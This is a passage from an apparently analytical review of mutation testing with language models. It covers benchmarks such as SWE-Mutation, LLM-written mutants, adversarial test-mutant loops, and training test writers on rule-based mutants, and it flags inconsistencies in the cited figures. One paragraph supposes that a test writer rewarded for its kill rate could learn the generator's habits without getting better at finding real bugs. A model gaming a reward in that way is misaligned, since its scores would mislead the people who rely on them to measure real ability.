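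| Method | Java equivalents found | Java false alarms | C equivalents found | C false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 23 of 249 | 24 | 23 of 453 | 2 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 160 of 249 | 9 | 438 of 453 | 11 |

The best models were UniXCoder for Java and CodeT5+ for C. UniXCoder has only 110 million parameters and takes about 0.04 seconds per mutant, so it is small and fast enough to run on every surviving mutant, but it missed 36% of the equivalent Java mutants.

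The experiment probably overstates how well the fine-tuned models work, because the training and test mutants come from the same few programs (19 in Java and 18 in C). It may also understate what prompting can do now, because it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a prompt that allowed only a yes or no, without reasoning. The results don't show how well either approach would work on mutants written by a language model.

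The compiler method scored far lower than the fine-tuned models, partly because the researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer. The average scores also don't reflect one advantage of the method: identical compiled code proves that a mutant is equivalent, while a trained model can only predict it.

Yu and colleagues label their mutants by a majority vote among three models and compare the labels with human ones. The agreement rate alone is not enough to judge such a method, because when equivalent mutants are rare, always answering "not equivalent" will match most human labels. That answer would be right for almost 90% of the surviving mutants generated by language models in Wang and colleagues' study.

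Straubinger and colleagues found much worse results when they let a test-writing model judge which mutants were equivalent. They gave GPT-4o mini 7,380 mutants of ten Python projects and allowed it to declare a mutant equivalent at any point, but told it to keep trying to kill the mutant even then. Between them, their methods flagged 2,427 different mutants as equivalent. Tests aimed at those mutants killed 1,086 of them, and tests written for other mutants killed another 599. The researchers examined 122 of the remaining 742 and found that simple tests could kill 98. From that sample, they estimate that about 146 of the 2,427 flagged mutants (6%) were equivalent.

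A valid test that kills a mutant by checking its behaviour proves that the mutant is not equivalent, but failing to find such a test doesn't prove that it is. It is therefore safer to try to kill a mutant before accepting a model's claim that it is equivalent. In this experiment, that step alone exposed 1,685 false claims, or 69% of the total.

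## SWE-Mutation: three kinds of mutant in whole repositories

A benchmark can exclude equivalent mutants by accepting only mutants that an existing test already kills. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to whole software repositories in *SWE-Mutation*. They had seven language models write tests, then compared how many mutants the tests killed among those generated by fixed rules, by a prompted model, and by an agent (a model that can explore the code and run commands).

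The benchmark contains 2,636 mutants for 800 programming tasks. Of these, 1,664 are for the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 972 are for 300 tasks in nine other languages. Each task starts from a problem reported on GitHub and includes the developers' fix and tests, among them the tests that trigger the bug. The fixed code serves as the reference program.

A test writer gets a description of the problem and the code that still contains the bug. It either writes test files from scratch (test generation) or improves existing tests that miss the bug (test repair). In both tasks, a good test fails when run on the buggy code, so the writer has no easy way to check that its tests would pass on the reference program.

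Test generation uses the ordinary mutation score. Test repair gives credit only for what the new tests add:

score = mutants that the new tests kill and the old ones miss ÷ all mutants that the old ones miss

Good tests seem to matter a great deal in this setting. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when it relied on its own tests and 81.6% when it had the developers' tests. Part of that gain is unfair, though, because SWE-bench also uses the developers' tests to grade solutions.

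### How the agent makes a mutant

Claude Sonnet 4 does the agent's work, in four steps:

1. **Locate.** The system limits the agent to the files that the developers' fix changed. It also runs the triggering tests and gives the agent a map of the code they execute.
2. **Mutation.** The agent reads the developers' tests, chooses a strategy and plants a bug. It must explain why the bug is hard to detect.
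3. **Judge.** The system checks that the mutant changes only the permitted files, that it parses or compiles, and that it fails at least one triggering test. The agent can revise a mutant that does not pass, up to a limit.
4. **Self-Play.** A model writes ten test suites for the task. The system ranks the mutants that survive more than three of them and keeps the top half.

Sun and colleagues drew the strategies from mistakes people and models make. Some break a function's contract, for example by removing a default timeout. Others move a boundary, mishandle a data type, corrupt state that persists between calls, or change a detail that a test checks, such as the wording of an error message.

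### Two of the mutants

One of the paper's examples changes how a cache empties itself:

```python
def clear(self):
    self._store.clear()    # original
    self._store = {}       # mutant
```

Both versions leave the cache empty, so a test that clears it and looks for an old entry passes on both. They behave differently when another object holds a reference to the same dictionary. The original empties that shared dictionary, while the mutant creates a new one and leaves the old entries readable by the other object. A test has to set up that second reference to kill the mutant.

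The other example comes from Django, a web framework. When Django drew a row of checkboxes, it used one dictionary of attributes for the whole row. A ticked box set `checked` in that dictionary, so every later box appeared ticked too. The developers' fix copies the dictionary before setting `checked`. The mutant makes the copy only if the dictionary has no `checked` entry yet, and otherwise changes the caller's dictionary directly, as the old code did.

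An ordinary row of checkboxes still works, because its shared dictionary starts without a `checked` entry. The mutant misbehaves only when a caller passes a dictionary that already has a different value for `checked`, such as `False`, which the mutant overwrites. A rule that swaps operators or constants would not produce either of these mutants.

### Seven test writers, three sources

The three-way comparison uses test generation on the Python tasks. Sun and colleagues made the rule-based mutants by applying Cosmic Ray's operators at random to the files that the fix had changed. They made the prompted-model mutants by giving Claude 4 the same files and a few examples of the agent's strategies. Both methods produced four mutants per task. The table shows the percentage of mutants that each model's tests killed, and the last column shows the percentage of tasks for which the model's test suite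 ran at all.

| Test writer | Rules | Prompted model | Agent | Suites that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 42.6 | 79.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 39.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 36.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.2 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55.6 | 35.3 | 25.6 | 59.8 |

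The seven models score an average of 71.04% on the rule-based mutants, 55.01% on the prompted model's and 39.81% on the agent's. The paper's text gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 85.40% on the rule-based mutants, but its table gives 75.43%, and only that figure is consistent with the published average. All seven models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well models can write tests in late 2026.

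Sun and colleagues argue that rule-based mutants fail to distinguish between models. Six of the seven models score between 72% and 75% on these mutants, but between 33% and 64% on the agent's. The paper's confidence intervals for test repair extend about two points either side of each score. If the rule-based scores are similarly uncertain, they cannot distinguish among the five models ranging from Kimi K2 to Qwen3-Coder, whose scores lie within two points of each other.

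But much of the range on the agent's mutants comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next five models span 9 points on the agent's mutants and 12 on the prompted model's, so mutants from a simple prompt separate them at least as well as the agent's do. The seven models rank in the same order on all three kinds of mutant. This is partly because the researchers apparently scored the same test suites each time, but the small differences on rule-based mutants are evidently not just noise.

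Rule-based mutants can produce a wide spread of scores with other test writers, so how well a set of mutants separates writers depends on the writers too. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) had ten models write tests for 1,210 files from repositories in the original SWE-bench. Mutation scores ran from 0.5% for CodeLlama 7B to 18.8% for GPT-4o. Much of that spread came from differences in the models' ability to write passing tests at all. CodeLlama 7B wrote at least one passing test for only 4.1% of the files, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o.

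A wide spread of scores is useful only if it reflects an ability to find real bugs, and one result suggests that the agent's mutants measure this ability imperfectly. The scores above come from mini-SWE-agent, a simple tool that lets a model work through shell commands. When the models used Claude Code, which has dedicated editing tools, they caught the original bug much more often. The share of test suites that failed on the bug and passed on the fix rose from 10.2% to 20.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 12.4% to 26.8% for Qwen3-Coder, but these two models' kill rates changed by three points or less. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5's kill rate rose substantially, from 63.7% to 71.7%.

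### How the filters affect the comparison

The agent's mutants are harder to kill partly because the Self-Play step discards the easy ones. Mutants from the other two sources were not filtered this way. Suppose tests kill half of a generator's mutants 95% of the time and the other half 47% of the time, for an average of 71%. Keeping only the harder half lowers the average to 47%, although the generator has not changed.

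The requirement that a mutant fail a triggering test has the opposite effect. It removes equivalent mutants and mutants in code that no test runs. The rule-based set still contains such mutants, and they lower its kill rate. With the same filters, the rule-based rate could therefore be above or below 71%.

Sun and colleagues also compared the quality of the mutants, using 100 from each source on 25 tasks:

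| | Rules | Prompted model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants that compile | 100% | 84% | 93% |
| Real bugs with a coupled mutant | 38% | 72% | 100% |
| Coupled mutants | 39% | 59% | 70% |

The Judge step accepts only mutants that fail a triggering test, so every accepted mutant is coupled, and every task that has one has a matched bug. The agent's 100% is therefore not evidence that its mutants are realistic.

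Judging by the other two figures for the agent, the sample probably includes mutants from before this check, since accepted mutants would all compile and be coupled. Even so, a high detection rate would be unsurprising, because if each mutant independently has a 70% chance of being coupled, at least one of four attempts will match a bug with probability 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.

The rule-based detection rate of 38% cannot be right. With four mutants per task, the 39 coupled mutants must come from at least ten of the 25 tasks, so the rate is at least 40%. It could be much higher if the coupled mutants were spread over more tasks. A smaller problem is that the paper defines coupling rates as shares of the valid mutants, but no whole number of mutants out of 84 gives 59%, so the researchers seem to have divided by all 100. Dividing by the mutants that compile gives 70% for the prompted model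 and 75% for the agent, which reduces the agent's lead from 11 percentage points to five.

Much of the agent's coupling comes from guidance on where to make the change. In a separate experiment, 69% of its mutants failed a triggering test when the agent had the Locate step's file limits and map of the code, compared with 15% when it didn't. The figure for random rule-based changes, which were made in the right files, was 39%.

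One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about the Judge step. For a bug in Babel, a JavaScript compiler, Qwen3-Coder wrote a test that missed the mutant. The test is identical to the triggering test the paper shows. Unless the task has another triggering test, the system should have rejected this mutant.

### Triggering tests that demand too much

A correct program can fail a triggering test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention.

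For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description. An agent could rename the function everywhere in the program without changing what users see. The triggering tests would then fail, so the mutant would pass the Judge step, but a test writer working from the description could not be expected to kill it.

Sun and colleagues' last group of strategies can lead to mutants of this kind. In one example, the message "Resource not found" becomes "The requested item does not exist", and only a test that checks the exact wording can detect the change. Yu and colleagues, whose system loosens tests that reject equivalent mutants, would treat such a test as too specific. Without a similar check, some of the agent's mutants may be hard to kill because a good test should accept them.

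OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the fix or the exact description for some tasks. This data leakage may inflate the kill rates on those tasks.

### What counts as a kill

The paper does not state whether a suite must pass on the reference program before its failures count as kills. This matters because the test writers could not run their tests on that program. When models generated tests with mini-SWE-agent, only 8% to 30% of each model's suites failed on the original bug and passed on the fix. Many of the other suites may be wrong, though not all, since a valid suite can miss the original bug.

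The checkbox mutant shows how a false kill could arise. Sun and colleagues credit Claude Sonnet 4.5 with killing it with a test that draws a row of ticked and unticked boxes and checks that the second is unticked. But the mutant draws that row correctly, so the check should pass. The printed test also uses a variable, `form`, that it never defines. Unless the paper left out a line, the test crashes on every version of the program, including the reference.

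The rule-based scores also look suspicious because the best test writer in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does worse than two other models when only suites that run are counted. GLM-4.6's suites ran for 74.6% of the tasks. Each task has four rule-based mutants, and a suite that does not run cannot legitimately kill any of them, so GLM-4.6 could score at most 74.6%. It scored 73.9%, which means its working suites killed 99% of the mutants in those tasks. The same calculation gives 93% for GPT-oss-120B but only 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

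A 99% kill rate is hard to believe for random changes, some of which must be equivalent or lie in code that the tests never reach. Invalid tests cannot fully explain it, because they would fail on the agent's mutants too, and GLM-4.6 killed only 40% of those. The researchers may have scored the two sets differently. Until the discrepancy is explained, the narrow range of scores on rule-based mutants is weak evidence that such mutants cannot distinguish between models.

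*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), which also uses SWE-bench Verified, follows a stricter procedure. Its researchers first ran every suite on the original code. They counted a mutant as killed only if a test that had passed on the original code failed on the mutant, and they excluded mutants that broke when the tests tried to load them.

### Filtering every source alike

A fair comparison would have every generator change the same functions and give each the same information about the tests. It would accept only mutants that compile, fail a valid triggering test and do not repeat an earlier one. It would either skip the selection for difficulty or select from every source with the same ten test suites. Either way, it would keep the same number of mutants per task from each source. It should also report how many candidates each source needed. Rules can make many candidates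 with little compute, so a rule-based generator might produce enough hard mutants even if most of its output is easy.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, come closer to this. They mutated the functions that developers had changed in SWE-bench Verified, using 32 rules and, separately, GPT-5-mini. They tried each rule ten times per fix where it applied, and the model wrote ten variants per task. They checked both sets for duplicates and equivalents in the same way, and kept the mutants that survived all the existing tests.

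| | Rules | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving mutants | 209 | 1,915 |
| Tasks with a survivor | 50 | 380 |
| Faulty patches that the resulting tests caught | 43 | 317 |

The model's lead in survivors is not entirely fair, because it could read the existing tests and the prompt asked for changes likely to pass them. The last row is more informative. Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write new tests aimed at the survivors, then ran them on patches from ten coding agents that had passed the original tests. (The paper gives a total of 38 for the rules, but its figures for the individual agents add up to 43.)

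Among mutants that passed the filters, the rules led to about one caught patch for every five mutants, and the model to one for every six. Each rule-based mutant was about as useful as one from the model, but the model produced nine times as many that passed. Only 12 of the 329 caught patches needed a test that came from the rules.

### Changing the model that writes the mutants

Because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote SWE-Mutation's mutants, other Claude models might kill them more easily. Sun and colleagues checked this by regenerating the mutants for all 500 Python tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then with Qwen3-Coder. They scored the same seven test writers on test repair, using Claude Code.

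Every score fell, by 0.6 to 1.1 points with DeepSeek-V3.1's mutants and by 1.0 to 1.4 with Qwen3-Coder's. No individual change was statistically significant. On average, the two Claude models lost only about 0.3 points more than the other five, so any advantage from model family is tiny.

The researchers report rank correlations with the original results of 0.96 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. But the published scores put the seven models in the same order all three times, which would make both correlations 1. With seven models, one swap between neighbours would give 0.96, and two would give 0.93. Either way, the ranking hardly depends on which of the three models writes the mutants.

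This stability applies to test writers that have not trained on the mutants, so it does not show what would happen if the kill rate became a reward. The check changed the model behind the agent but kept the recipe, including the list of strategies, which a test writer could learn in training. The test writer might then call every method twice, pass an empty value to every function and keep a second reference to every dictionary before clearing it.

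Those habits would raise the writer's score on mutants from all three generators, because the generators follow the same strategies. Switching generators would leave the score and the ranking almost unchanged, even if the writer had become no better at finding real bugs. Some of the habits are good testing practice and might well help with real bugs, but only a training experiment can measure that. The experiment would need a held-out generator that uses different strategies as well as a different model.

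## Mutants written to slip past the existing tests

Li and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini the existing tests for SWE-bench programs and asked it for mutants likely to pass them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to show a model the tests.

The exercises are short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, two collections that researchers use to test code-writing models. Each has a description, a correct solution and a few basic tests (7.7 on average in HumanEval and 3 in MBPP). The model receives all of these and writes one faulty version of the solution, which must pass every basic test but fail on other valid inputs. Its instructions are to find a blind spot in the tests, plan a small change and "mentally dry-run" each test. EvalPlus, which has about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as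 many for MBPP, then checks whether the fault is real.

Kiele and colleagues sort the mutants into four classes. The examples below are versions of the shipping function `fee`. The basic tests are at 20, 50 and 80, and a larger suite adds a test at 49.60.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | does not compile, or times out on the basic tests | leaves out a bracket |
| Rejected | fails a basic test | swaps the two fees |
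| Success | passes the basic tests but fails the larger suite | rounds the total first |
| Undetected | passes both | truncates the total |

A mutant in the Success class is a verified fault. An undetected mutant may be equivalent, like the one that truncates the total, or it may be a real fault that the larger suite also misses.

### Results with the tests shown and hidden

Each model wrote one mutant per exercise. The table shows the percentage that were verified faults:

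| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8 | 12.2 | 79.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1 | 11.6 | 73.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 20.7 | 72.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5 | 17.1 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 31.7 | 5.5 | 38.9 | 9.5 |

The paper's headline figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, though the HumanEval figure in the abstract is 87.7%. The average over all five models on HumanEval is about 63% with the tests shown and 13% with them hidden. On MBPP, the averages are about 64% and 22%. A second prompt, which made the models fill in a fixed template before writing the mutant, hardly changed the result for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini but cut GPT-4.1 Mini's HumanEval rate to 16.5%.

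When the tests were hidden, at least 163 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 164 HumanEval mutants were real faults: 143 failed a basic test and another 20 failed only the larger suite. Those 20 make up just 12.2% of the mutants because the basic tests caught most of the faults. Both benchmarks have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the tests in training, but if Gemini could recall them, hiding them should have made much less difference.

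One of the researchers examined the 65 undetected mutants that Gemini wrote after being shown the tests, and judged 49 to be real faults that EvalPlus misses. For example, one exercise is to count how often a substring occurs in a string, and no test uses an empty substring. Another seven mutants rely on unclear descriptions, such as one for merging three dictionaries that doesn't specify which value to keep when they share a key. The researcher classed the remaining nine as equivalent, including three that fail only on inputs the description rules out.

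That is nine of the 508 mutants that passed the basic tests, or less than 2%, compared with 10% to 14% of survivors for the stronger models in the 851-bug study. Equivalent mutants are probably easier to avoid in short functions with written descriptions, and weaker models may avoid fewer of them. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 100 HumanEval mutants that passed the basic tests. Of these, 48 also passed EvalPlus, and the researchers did not check those 48 by hand.

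A mutant that passes one set of tests can still be easy to catch with others. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety as the share of EvalPlus tests that a verified fault fails. The median was roughly 10% to 30% when the models were given the existing tests, about the same as when they were not, and not clearly different from mutmut's. If a mutant fails 20% of the EvalPlus tests, ten of them drawn at random will catch it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

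### What mutmut's 4.4% measures

The rule-based tool in the comparison, mutmut, produced these mutants:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 1,063 | 1,516 |
| Rejected | 1,473 | 1,519 |
| Success | 126 | 195 |
| Undetected | 179 | 197 |
| Total | 2,841 | 3,427 |

Verified faults make up 4.4% of the HumanEval total and 5.7% of the MBPP total. These rates depend heavily on the basic tests, because mutmut applies its rules wherever they fit, whether or not the tests would catch the result. Better tests would reject more of the mutants and lower the rates. Excluding invalid mutants from the denominator raises the rates to 7.1% and 10.2%.

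In ordinary mutation testing, the mutants that the tests reject are useful because they show what the tests can catch. The basic HumanEval tests kill 1,473 of the 1,778 valid mutants, a mutation score of 83%, and EvalPlus raises the score to 90%.

Another problem is that mutmut made about 17 mutants per HumanEval exercise, while each model made one. Mutmut's 126 verified faults are close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 144 and more than three of the other four models produced. A fairer comparison would count the exercises for which each method found at least one verified fault. Kiele and colleagues do not report this for mutmut, but it cannot be more than 126 of the 164 HumanEval exercises (77%) or 195 of the 378 in MBPP (52%). Gemini reached 88% and 79% with one mutant per exercise. It still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the per-mutant rates of 87.8% and 4.4% suggest.

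The model also takes less time than mutmut per verified fault, although it takes longer to write each mutant. On HumanEval, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 29.7 seconds per mutant and 36.6 seconds per verified fault, while mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant and 54.0 seconds per verified fault. On MBPP, the model took 22.5 seconds per verified fault and mutmut took 41.5 (the paper gives 41.9). These figures leave out the price of the model's tokens. Showing the tests to the model makes the prompt longer, but it reduced the tokens used per verified fault for every model except GPT-4.1 Mini.

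### Letting the model try again

In a further experiment, the two Gemini models had up to three attempts per exercise. If a mutant was invalid, the model received the error message. If the mutant was rejected, the model received the input of the basic test that failed, the mutant's output and the correct output. If the mutant was undetected, the model received a request for a different approach.

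With retries, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 98.2% with the tests shown, and from 12.2% to 83.5% with them hidden, although each rejection revealed one of the hidden tests. Showing all the tests from the start mainly reduced the number of attempts, from an average of 2.27 per exercise to 1.19.

The retries also depend on EvalPlus, a larger test suite that a developer working on real code would not have. Without one, the model would get no feedback that a mutant that passed the basic tests might be equivalent to the original program.

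### Tests as background and tests as a target

Wang and colleagues had already tried adding a method's unit tests to the LLMut prompt, using 306 of their bugs, and found that it did not help:

| | GPT-4o, no tests | GPT-4o, with tests | DeepSeek-V3, no tests | DeepSeek-V3, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected | 85.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Coupling rate | 52.2% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
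| Mutation score | 77.3% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 75.3% |

Kiele and colleagues suggest that the models treated the tests as background information because LLMut prompts them for mutants without instructing them to get past the tests. The mutation scores fit this explanation. If GPT-4o had used the tests to avoid detection, the tests should have killed fewer of its mutants, but they killed slightly more.

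The two studies also measure success differently. If the prompt includes the tests that trigger a bug, a mutant that passes every test in the prompt cannot be coupled to that bug. A model that followed Kiele and colleagues' instructions perfectly could therefore do very badly on Wang and colleagues' measures. Kiele and colleagues did not compare their mutants with real bugs, so their results show that a model can find gaps in a test suite, but not that programmers' mistakes tend to occur in those gaps.

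### AdverTest: two agents taking turns

If mutants can expose gaps in a suite, a second model can write tests to close them. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, built this into a loop called AdverTest:

1. One agent writes tests for a Java method, and another writes mutants that each change one line.
2. AdverTest runs the tests on the mutants. It ignores any test failure that also occurs on the reference program.
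3. The test agent sees the changed line in each surviving mutant and writes a test to kill it.
4. The mutant agent writes new mutants on lines that no test runs and on lines where earlier mutants survived.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step, and the test agent has the last turn.

Chang and colleagues evaluated the final tests on 200 real bugs from Defects4J. HITS and ChatUniTest also use language models, while EvoSuite and Randoop are older tools that do not.

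| Method | Bugs found with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Bugs found with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| AdverTest | 66.6% | 57.1% |
| HITS | 61.4% | 33.9% |
| ChatUniTest | 13.5% | 21.6% |

EvoSuite found 44.4% and Randoop 30.2%. The paper's headline gain of 8.56% over HITS is relative, and the absolute difference is about five percentage points. AdverTest was also cheaper with DeepSeek, at $0.27 per method compared with $0.41.

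The researchers tested the difference between AdverTest and HITS for significance only with both models' results combined. AdverTest found 95 bugs that HITS missed, and HITS found 57 that AdverTest missed. That is a net gain of 38 out of 400, or 9.5 points, but the published rates give an average gain of 14 points. The rates also do not match whole numbers of bugs out of 200, so they may be averages over projects or runs.

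#### How much the source of the mutants matters

Chang and colleagues then changed one part of AdverTest at a time and ran each version on 50 of the bugs with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Version | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Full AdverTest | 27 |
| Major's rule-based mutants instead of the model's | 23 |
| Test agent knows that mutants survived, but not which | 20 |
| Test agent sees uncovered lines instead of mutants | 17 |
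| First set of tests only, no loop | 13 |

Compared with the first set of tests, the full loop found 14 more bugs and the loop with Major's mutants found 10 more. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the test agent specific surviving mutants to kill, whichever generator made them. The remaining four bugs are weak evidence that the model's mutants are better. Even if the two versions differed on only those four bugs, chance alone would favor the same version on all four one time in eight.

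Mutants can lead to a test that exposes a real bug, as in one example from a charting library. A layout method crashed when the left block was wider than its container, because the width remaining for the right block was negative. The corrected code uses `Math.max` to prevent this. The mutant agent wrote 70 mutants, and two brought the crash back by removing `Math.max` or replacing it with `Math.min`. Both survived the first tests, so the test agent wrote a test with a left block wider than the container. That test also exposed the original bug.

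But the mutant agent could only do this because it worked on the corrected program. A developer who doesn't yet know about the bug has no `Math.max` to remove. The other approaches also started from the corrected programs, but a system that mutates the code can gain more from seeing the fix. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that mutants seldom fall on lines the fix added. They don't report how many do, and the mutant agent may write 50 or more mutants for a method each time it runs.

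#### Mutants on lines that had none

Chang and colleagues also built a Python version and tried it on 12 bugs that date from after GPT-OSS-120B's training. It often left important lines without a mutant. The tests already ran those lines, so they did not appear as gaps in coverage. There was also no surviving mutant to prompt a better test. When the researchers told the mutant agent to cover these lines too, the number of bugs found rose from seven to 11.

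The sample is tiny, and the researchers appear to have made the change after seeing the loop fail on these same bugs. The result still fits those for SMART, where making a model mutate every chunk of a method brought the largest gain.

For one Python bug, the mutant agent changed `except TypeError` to `except BaseException`, which led to a test that exposed the bug. The buggy version has no such clause, so this mutant also depended on the fix.

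### A different exam for each suite

Chang and colleagues tracked the mutation score over nine turns. It rose whenever the test agent added tests and fell whenever the mutant agent added mutants, because the larger set of mutants was harder for the same tests to catch.

Excluding invalid mutants, the basic HumanEval tests kill 83% of mutmut's mutants, 87% of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without seeing the tests, and 2.5% (4 of 157) of those it wrote after seeing them. The last score mostly measures how good Gemini is at getting past tests. The same tests score 31% when the less capable GPT-4.1 Mini writes the mutants instead.

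Comparing two suites is even harder if each has its own mutants. Suppose suite A tests `fee` at 20, 50 and 80, while suite B tests it only at 20 and 80. A model sees one suite at a time and writes four mutants to get past it, not always successfully:

| Mutant | Written for | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounds the total first | A | survives | survives |
| ships an empty basket free | A | survives | survives |
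| charges 5 on orders over 1,000 | A | survives | survives |
| `>=` becomes `>` | A and B | killed | survives |
| 50 becomes 51 | B | killed | survives |
| 0 becomes 1 | B | killed | killed |
| swaps the two fees | B | killed | killed |

Suite A scores 1/4 (25%) on the mutants written for it, and suite B scores 2/4 (50%) on those written for B. But suite A contains every test in suite B and one more, so it cannot be worse. When both suites are run on all seven different mutants, A scores 4/7 (57%) and B scores 2/7 (29%), which is the right order.

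A university course used the same solution with the game Code Defenders, in which one student writes mutants and another writes tests to catch them. The University of Leicester's *Code Defenders! Gamification and assessment of software testing* explains that winning a game shows only which of the two students was stronger. To grade the students fairly, the teachers ran all the tests against all the mutants and a set of known ones.

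A pool of mutants can still be unfair to the test suites used to create it. Language benchmarks had a similar problem when researchers made them harder by removing the questions that were easy for a particular model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this to four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Nearly all the models scored lower, but their ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and that model's score tended to fall the most. Human annotators were also more likely to disagree on the remaining questions. Mutants that exploit an unclear description could similarly distort a mutation score.

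*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can also eliminate whatever the filtering model already does well, including skills that a good test should cover. For example, keeping only the mutants that survive suite A leaves the three at the top of the table. A new suite with tests at 0, 49.60 and 2,000 would kill all three and score 100%, but it would miss the boundary at 50, which suite A checks. The pool therefore needs to keep the mutants that existing suites already kill. For a fair comparison, it also needs mutants written to get past the new suite, and every suite has to run again on the enlarged pool.

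It is simpler to use a set of mutants chosen in advance. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored several test generators on the same 1,144 PIT mutants of HumanEval problems in Java, so their scores are comparable. The paper's tool, MutGen, killed 89.5% of the mutants, compared with 77.9% for the same language model without feedback about the mutants and 69.5% for EvoSuite. But MutGen's prompts described the mutants used to score it, so its lead may be smaller on mutants that were not in its prompts.

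Freezing the mutants also keeps a training reward fair between attempts at the same task. Training can still add new mutants between rounds, including some from a bug writer that is itself learning. The reward may then stay flat while the tests improve, or rise because the new mutants are easier, so measuring progress requires a fixed, held-out set of mutants.

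## Training a test writer on rule-based mutants: MIST-RL and Ockhamareto

A rule-based generator makes the same few changes to every program, so a test writer trained on its mutants may learn little beyond which inputs expose those changes. Wang and colleagues measured how narrow Major's changes are by comparing syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts such as calls, conditions and literal values. Of Major's mutants, 69.2% are one edit away from the original tree and 27.8% are two. They introduce only two new types of part, literals and empty statements, while mutants from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 introduce 49.

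Mutants from language models follow patterns too. With LLMut and DeepSeek-V3, 90% of the mutants are within two edits of the original code. Literals, two-operand expressions and newly created objects make up 68% of the code elements they introduce. The syntax tree also doesn't show how hard a mutant is to detect, since changing `>=` to `>` is a single edit that only one input may reveal.

### Three inputs for every comparison

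MIST-RL, a training method from March 2026, has six kinds of mutation operator. They change arithmetic, comparisons, `and`/`or`, assignments such as `+=`, constants and signs. Here is a function that they could mutate:

```python
def fare(age):
    if age < 18:
        return 6
    return 10
```

By the rules that Zhu and colleagues list, `<` becomes `<=`, `>=` or `!=`, and each number n becomes n + 1, n − 1, −n, 0 or 1. This gives 18 mutants. For ages in whole years, these tests kill them:

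| Change | Mutants | Ages that kill them |
|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` | 1 | 18 |
| `<` becomes `!=` | 1 | 19 and over |
| `<` becomes `>=` | 1 | any |
| 18 becomes 19 | 1 | 18 |
| 18 becomes 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 18 becomes 1, 0 or −18 | 3 | 1 to 17 |
| 6 becomes another number | 5 | under 18 |
| 10 becomes another number | 5 | 18 and over |

Tests at 17, 18 and 19 kill all 18 mutants. Any comparison of a whole number with a constant can be tested the same way, by checking the exact result at the constant and its two neighbours.

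Inputs that expose changes to the other operators can also be chosen by simple rules. Changing `and` to `or` affects the result only when one side is true and the other false. Changing `+` to `-` affects it whenever the second operand isn't zero. Operands of 2 and 2 can't distinguish addition, multiplication and exponentiation, which all give 4, while 3 and 5 give a different result for each operation. MIST-RL and Ockhamareto, a method from August 2026, both give the test writer the reference program, so it can read the constants from the code.

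Much of this is sound testing. Textbooks teach it as boundary-value analysis, and programmers do confuse `<` with `<=`. In the study of 357 Java faults, mutants that alter comparisons were among those most often coupled to faults that coverage had missed.

The recipe fails when a bug is unrelated to any constant in the correct program. Suppose a programmer writes `if age and age < 18`, meaning to check that an age was supplied. Python treats 0 as false, so a baby pays the adult fare of 10. The tests at 17, 18 and 19 all pass. A test at 0 would find the bug, but it kills no mutant that the test at 17 hasn't already killed.

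A test suite can score high without the full recipe. Tests at 10 and 40 kill 15 of the 18 mutants (83%), though neither value is near the boundary.

### From one set of rules to another

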